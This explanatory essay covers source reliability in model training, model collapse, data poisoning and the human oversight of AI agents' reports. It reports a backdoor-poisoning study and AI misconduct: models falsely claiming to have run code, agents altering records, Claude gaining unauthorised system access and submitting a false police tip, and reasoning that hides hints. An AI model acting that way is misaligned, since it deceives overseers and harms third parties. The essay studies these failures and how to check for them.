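Models can learn something about sources without being designed to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. One tag appeared only on statements that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, such as one saying that xyz was a queen, and the other appeared only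 on statements that did not.

The model then trained on new statements with both tags, this time without questions and answers to test them. It later answered questions about the new names better when those names had appeared with the reliable tag. The effect was small, though stronger in larger models, and the data were artificial.

This is roughly what a reductionist would want, because the model gave more weight to a source with a good record. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made both tags equally unreliable, the model stopped distinguishing between them. This reliance on track record may also explain why famous institutions made no difference in the study by Slocum and colleagues, whose documents gave the model no chance to test what those institutions said.

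A good record could also lead a model to accept a source's mistakes. When the better tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed its occasional false statements more readily than true statements with the worse tag, even though other training text contradicted the false ones. The model can judge a source's record only by its agreement with other text, so if most pages repeat a popular misconception, an accurate source will look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way. Coady made the same objection to reductionists, arguing that their evidence for testimony is more testimony, and a model that has only text to learn from can't answer it by checking claims through observation.

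Developers can help a model learn about sources by labelling them. Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. Their model averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 55.7 and needed 50 per cent more text to match it. Tests that replaced the addresses with codes suggested that the main benefit came from showing the model which pages belonged together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that web addresses speed up training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), training on data that was seven-eighths junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a marker to the useful text, much like a site's name, limited the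 loss.

These results concern efficient learning more than truth, since a site can be rich in information and still give the wrong doses. Models also respond to what a web address looks like. Gao and colleagues improved some answers by putting an invented address, factquizmaster.com, before the question. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models have become better at telling what is true but not at judging how reliable a source is.

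### How repeated sampling loses rare cases

As models write more of the web, later models are trained partly on their text. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can result when this repeats over generations.

Imagine 100 pages about a ferry, two of which mention that the last boat leaves an hour early on Christmas Eve. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new pages, so each has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning Christmas Eve. The next model learns only from the new pages. The chance that none of them mentions it is

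(1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 0.13

Once the fact disappears from the text, no later model can recover it. If it survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 28 per cent after two generations, more than half after five and about 70 per cent after ten. A fact that began on half the pages would almost certainly still be there.

Rare facts disappear in this example even though none of the models makes a mistake. They are lost by chance and can't be recovered, while common facts have enough copies to survive. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows mathematically that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word first occurred. A fact on 20 pages should therefore last about ten times as long as a fact on two. The traveller's usual sailing time is fairly safe,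 but a rare drug interaction is not, even though it could matter a great deal to the carer.

### Whether real models will collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a collection of the same size, trained the next model on that collection, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real articles. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about translation into more than 100 languages. But the decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles.

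Throwing away the human text was therefore a large part of the problem, and nobody deletes the web after training a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations with small models trained on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, errors rose every time. When the new stories joined the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this test had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

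They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. Let e be the error that one generation adds. If new data replace old, the added error after n generations is n × e, which grows without limit. If data accumulate, it is at most

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64e. After ten generations, the added error is 10e in the first case and no more than about 1.55e in the second. Accumulating data didn't preserve everything, however. In a test with pictures of faces, the models kept major differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

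Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this. They argue that even 1 per cent synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, can cause collapse, and that giving it less weight doesn't solve the problem unless its share shrinks towards nothing. Their result also comes from simple linear models. With an unlimited amount of training data, the error that remains because of synthetic data is approximately

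p² × D

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data can't remove this error, which is why they call it collapse. But at a share of 1 per cent it is only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the data were synthetic. At 24 per cent, the share of web pages that a model has written or edited, it would be about 6 per cent of that maximum.

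The two papers are compatible because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean that errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that errors stop shrinking as the data grow. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one case, a model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

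Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely if developers keep adding data and improving its quality. They expect models to lose some rare material, which would disproportionately harm minority groups, but they can't say how much or how soon. Two of the four researchers also worked on the study that defended accumulation, so the group isn't neutral, but the worked example supports the same conclusion.

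Research in 2026 has added detail without settling the matter. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) still has to choose a definition, and counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the amount of training data changes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the training data as the standard remedy, and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources instead of many makes a model more fragile.

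Released models have kept improving while the machine-written share of the web has grown, so catastrophic model collapse has not happened. It is harder to tell whether the models have lost variety. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the published evidence on recent models "mixed" and notes that most companies haven't disclosed how far they filter out synthetic text. Average test scores wouldn't necessarily reveal a loss of variety, because few tests cover rare topics such as Christmas Eve ferries.

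### A few hundred bad documents

The errors discussed so far were accidental. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied documents written to damage a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught a hidden fault: the model would produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

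About 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A hundred documents were too few. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect of the poisoning.

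This is a serious problem for anyone who trusts a collection of text because most of it is good. Adding those 250 documents would barely change the collection's average reliability. That average is useful for estimating the risk of an ordinary mistake on a randomly chosen page, but it is a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker can do, because the attacker chooses what to write and the model is trained on everything. Watching the finished model for signs of trouble may not help either, since it behaves normally until the phrase appears.

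The figure of 250 documents doesn't directly apply to false beliefs. Nothing else in the training text shows what should follow a meaningless phrase, so nothing contradicts the bad documents. Thousands of correct pages would contradict a false claim about a common drug, so planting one would probably take far more documents. A false claim about an obscure drug might not need more, but Souly and colleagues didn't test either kind of claim.

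### Checking the text before training

Developers can't check trillions of words by hand, so they use cheaper methods, each of which also discards or neglects some good text.

Quality filters are programs that score pages by how closely they resemble examples of good writing. They remove a lot of spam and gibberish, but repeated filtering helps less. When Gao and colleagues filtered a collection that the same program had already helped to select, the average test score rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. These filters also measure style more than truth, so a well-written page that gives the wrong dose of a drug will usually pass.

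Filters used to select web text for training can remove a disproportionate share of unusual language. Suppose one page in 1,000 is in a regional dialect, and a filter keeps 70 per cent of standard pages but only 20 per cent of dialect pages. The dialect's share falls to about one page in 3,500, and a second similar filter would reduce it to about one in 12,000. If later models learn from the output of a model trained on the filtered text, they start with fewer examples of the dialect, and it is likely to disappear sooner.

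Another option is to remove machine-written text from the training data, which *Context Collapse* (2026) lists among the remedies for model collapse. This slows the loss of rare cases and keeps one model's mistakes out of the next. But a detector will also reject accurate pages, such as a timetable that a clerk translated with a model. It will remove more pages about recent events than about old ones, because models wrote or edited a larger share of the recent pages.

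Deduplication, which removes repeated text, prevents a hundred copies of a sentence from counting as a hundred separate reports. Copies do influence training. Slocum and colleagues found that a much smaller set of documents could plant the more plausible false facts about as well, provided the model was trained on them many times. But deduplication wouldn't have stopped their main experiment, because a model can easily state the same falsehood in thousands of different ways. Deduplication also reduces ten independent reports to one if ten hotels each telephone the harbour and publish the answer in identical words.

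Developers can also weight sources, so that the model trains on text from a medical reference work more often than on text from an anonymous forum. This is probably the most useful of these methods for common drug doses. But it also gives the reference work's errors more weight, and it makes it harder to learn about people whom such works neglect, such as a small language community that may have a forum but no encyclopedia or newspaper.

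Text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains very little machine writing. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading companies already have collections of it, so the supply is safe. A rare fact can't disappear completely from a training set that keeps the original pages. But old text contains plenty of human errors, and a model trained only on it would have no information about a drug withdrawal in 2024. Old text therefore works better as a permanent part of the training set than as a replacement for newer text.

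The remaining method is to have a verifier check synthetic text before a model learns from it. The verifier doesn't need to be perfect. Let q be the share of synthetic statements that are true, a the share of true statements that pass, and b the share of false ones that pass. The share of true statements among those that pass is

qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

If 80 per cent of statements are true, and a verifier passes 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones, about 92 per cent of the statements that pass will be true. But if the verifier is another model that makes the same mistakes, it might also pass 90 per cent of the false ones, and the figure would stay at 80 per cent. For a given starting accuracy, the result depends on the ratio of the verifier's pass rate for true statements to its pass rate for false ones. This ratio is very large for a program that checks proofs or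 runs code, and much smaller for a chatbot that checks claims about drugs. Dohmatob and colleagues cite work by Feng and others on filtering synthetic data, but wrote in 2024 that a rigorous study of how well filtering works was still lacking.

Verifiers can also narrow what a model learns. If a verifier passes 90 per cent of true statements about common drugs but only 45 per cent of those about rare ones, it halves the ratio of true statements about rare drugs to those about common ones, even while overall accuracy improves. New facts are especially likely to be lost, because a verifier that compares each claim with older text will tend to reject them. For example, it might reject the correct times if the harbour changed its timetable last week. The developer could pay someone to check with the harbour, but the timetable might well change again before the model is released.

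## Human oversight that depends on reports

People who supervise AI systems rarely see what the systems do. An engineer who leaves an agent working overnight reads its summary in the morning. The engineer's managers read another summary, a regulator reads the company's published account, and a member of the public who notices something wrong may write to any of them. Each reader must decide how much to believe, usually without time to investigate everything.

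Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to compare its 1,000 web pages on drug doses with the manufacturers' leaflets and correct any pages that differ. The agent files a short report on each page, and a pharmacist has to approve the work. Unlike the carer at home, she can tell a right dose from a wrong one, but she has time to check only a few pages.

### What AI systems say about their own work

The pharmacist needs to know how often the agent's reports are true, whether or not they count as testimony. The research organisation Transluce found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. When users questioned this, it sometimes invented details, such as a laptop it said it had used. That model is now old, but case studies that Anthropic published in 2026 describe agents that altered records, hid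 a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic collected these cases to make abstract worries concrete, so they don't show how often such things happen.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

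A worrying remark in a model's reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 10 per cent of its answers and admits it in a quarter of those. If its reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the chance that it relied on one falls only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had broken its instructions. The model did a task and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed them. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted could lower its reward for the task. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

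This is encouraging, but the 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, it failed to report 22 per cent of its misbehaviour. A model also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. An agent that misreads a leaflet, for example, may honestly but wrongly report that the page matches.

Šekrst, who traced models' denials of consciousness to the example dialogues in their training, argues more generally that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if "I" refers to the system producing the statement and the reported state helps to cause it. For example, a recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence of today's weather, because today's weather has no effect on what the recording plays.

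One assistant that Šekrst tested denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 replies. When Šekrst asked it for a diary entry as itself, it nearly always described a human's day, with events such as a walk by a river.

The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst does not claim that the results apply to much larger commercial models. Whatever a model's size, though, the people who choose between its answers during training can't see its internal states, so they can't reward true statements about those states over false ones. They can reward true statements about its actions, but only if someone has kept a record of those actions.

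The pharmacist should therefore ask for a log that the hospital's own software writes whenever the agent opens or edits a page. The agent might write "I have checked this page" without opening it, but the log would then have no entry for that page. The log can't show whether the agent understood the leaflet, so she still has to check some of the doses herself.

### Laboratories' accounts of their own incidents

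The company that builds an AI system usually keeps its logs, and outsiders learn what the company chooses to publish. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and systems: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Most were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

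A company has a motive to play down such events, and Anthropic judged that these had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations affected, partly because they had asked it not to, so readers can't ask them for their version. But it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, so people outside the company could contradict a false account. That is a fairly good reason to believe what Anthropic wrote about the incidents it listed, but a weaker reason to believe that the list is complete, because an agency can't point out a missing incident that its own staff never noticed.

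Even an honest account can be incomplete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

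Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence that the list is complete than the July search, although a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots. Anthropic also reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. Concealment would have made searching transcripts less reliable.

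Anthropic's staff found the mistake because they were preparing to show the records to METR, which suggests that outside access can improve a company's reports before an evaluator has read anything.

A report can also mislead readers without containing a false sentence. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private figures that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who had seen only the public version could not have raised this objection.

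### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators can read the private version on behalf of everyone else, but the public then has to decide whether to trust the evaluators. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. METR (2026) judged in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later updated the review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

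Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

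METR's public disagreements with Anthropic partly answer the charge that the two are too close, since an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have avoided disagreeing in public. They don't answer the point about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't end the arrangement.

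Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a six-member METR team now has employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements with two earlier METR projects: a pilot study of four companies and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

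| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company can remove | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted | METR published the results |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews with staff | Any non-public information | METR published the results and described the important gaps |
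| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architectures | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether a redaction was justified |
| OpenAI's assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Confidential information | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |

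OpenAI has more assessors, but the four have different scopes, so they don't necessarily assess the same question. METR works with both companies, so any weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about both.

A developer's right to remove information from a report makes a large practical difference. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could report that hardly anything important to its conclusions was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for people who think AI is already advancing too fast, but the removal leaves readers to take the main finding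 largely on METR's word.

METR found that Anthropic's models are probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with much of the acceleration coming from AI. In November the chair of a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but this adds little evidence because METR drew them from Anthropic's own data.

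METR's right to describe what is missing helps readers even when METR doesn't use it. When an evaluator is free to complain about redactions and doesn't, readers have some evidence that nothing important is missing. If the evaluator had to keep quiet, they couldn't tell a complete report from one with its main evidence removed.

Having a second team read the same evidence would help even more. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might reach a different conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could have their own experts read the full report in confidence, which would give the public a second opinion without revealing Anthropic's secrets to its competitors.

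Governments have begun to ask for outside audits. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, while minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors should apply. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and a promise to hire one gives the public little reason for trust until people know what the auditor can see and what will be published.

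### Messages from the public

Members of the public often notice problems that neither companies nor evaluators look for, so police forces and regulators invite them to write in. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case.

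The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, as reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at the delay.

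Detectives have to consider tips from strangers without proof that they are reliable, because an anonymous stranger may be the only witness. They have been able to assume that most people who write about a murder believe they know something. Anyone who lies to the police risks prosecution, and only a few people write out of spite or for attention. The model had neither motive. It filled in a form because one was available, so the usual questions about a witness's motives would not have exposed it.

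No detective lost time over this tip. But a filter that stops false tips will probably stop some true ones too, and the police can't know how many unless someone reads a sample of what it rejects. Keeping the rejected tips also helped when Anthropic confessed, because the police could look up the submission and confirm what had happened to it.

Regulators have a similar problem with public comments on proposed rules. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) reports that the federal website accepted the comments, which made up more than half of the 1,810 it received. Weiss then withdrew them. In a test, people did no better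 than chance at telling them from comments written by humans.

How much harm this does depends on how officials use the comments. Officials can check a claim that a rule contradicts an existing law by reading both, so it hardly matters who wrote the comment. A comment such as "I would lose my insurance" is useful only if it describes a real person. Counting comments for and against a plan is worse still, since one program can supply a majority.

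Officials could reply to a random sample of the people who appear to have written. If they had contacted 50 of the 1,810 in the Medicaid case, about 28 messages would have gone to people who hadn't written anything or didn't exist. Ignoring all unsolicited comments would be easier, but it would silence the patients who would lose their insurance. It would also extend the liar's dividend to agencies and companies, which could dismiss real complaints as machine-written.

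### Checking 50 reports out of 1,000

The pharmacist can also use a random sample, but she is looking for something much rarer. Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 reports are false and she checks 50. Each report she picks has a 98 per cent chance of being true, so the chance that she finds none of the false ones is about

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

(The exact figure is 35.5 per cent, because she doesn't check the same page twice.) More than a third of the time, then, all 50 pages she checked would be correct and she would approve the 20 false reports. Even if 56 reports were false, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none of them. She would need to check about 140 pages to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 20.

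Random checks work better when a problem continues. If the agent files another 1,000 reports every month, 20 of them false, and she checks 50 each month, the chance that she finds no false reports in three months is less than 5 per cent. Random checks work badly against a single disastrous error. If only one report in the 1,000 is false, a sample of 50 has a 5 per cent chance of including it.

She could aim her checks better with a second program that flags suspicious reports. Suppose it flags 100 reports, including 15 of the 20 false ones, and she checks 40 of the flagged reports and 10 of the others. The chance that she finds no false reports falls below 0.1 per cent. But if the program makes the same mistakes as the agent and flags none of the false reports, she can find one only through her 10 checks of unflagged reports, and the chance that she finds none rises to about 80 per cent.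 She should use such a program only if she has reason to think its errors differ from the agent's, and should still check a good number of reports at random in case they don't.

Checking all 1,000 pages would avoid these risks, but at half an hour a page it would take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Checking 50 would take 25 hours. If the agent correctly found 30 pages with dangerous doses and the pharmacist published each correction only after checking it, those corrections would wait about six weeks on average. Patients could be harmed in that time because she refused to believe true reports.

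She can avoid most of this delay by treating warnings and reassurances differently. If the agent reports that a page gives ten times the right dose, she should take the page down immediately and check afterwards. A false alarm makes the page unavailable for half an hour, whereas ignoring a true warning could kill somebody. Even if only one such warning in ten is true, acting first is worthwhile provided that ignoring a true warning does more than ten times as much harm as a needless removal. Police treat tips similarly, investigating them before believing them.

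The policy fails if there are too many warnings to handle, as curl's maintainers found even when most of the reports they received were good. The pharmacist could ask the agent to attach the relevant line of the leaflet to each warning, which would cut the check from half an hour to a minute or two. Reports that a page is correct are less urgent, so she can leave most of them unchecked. But she should keep checking some at random without letting the agent know which, and if she finds a false one, she should stop approving the rest until she knows what went wrong.
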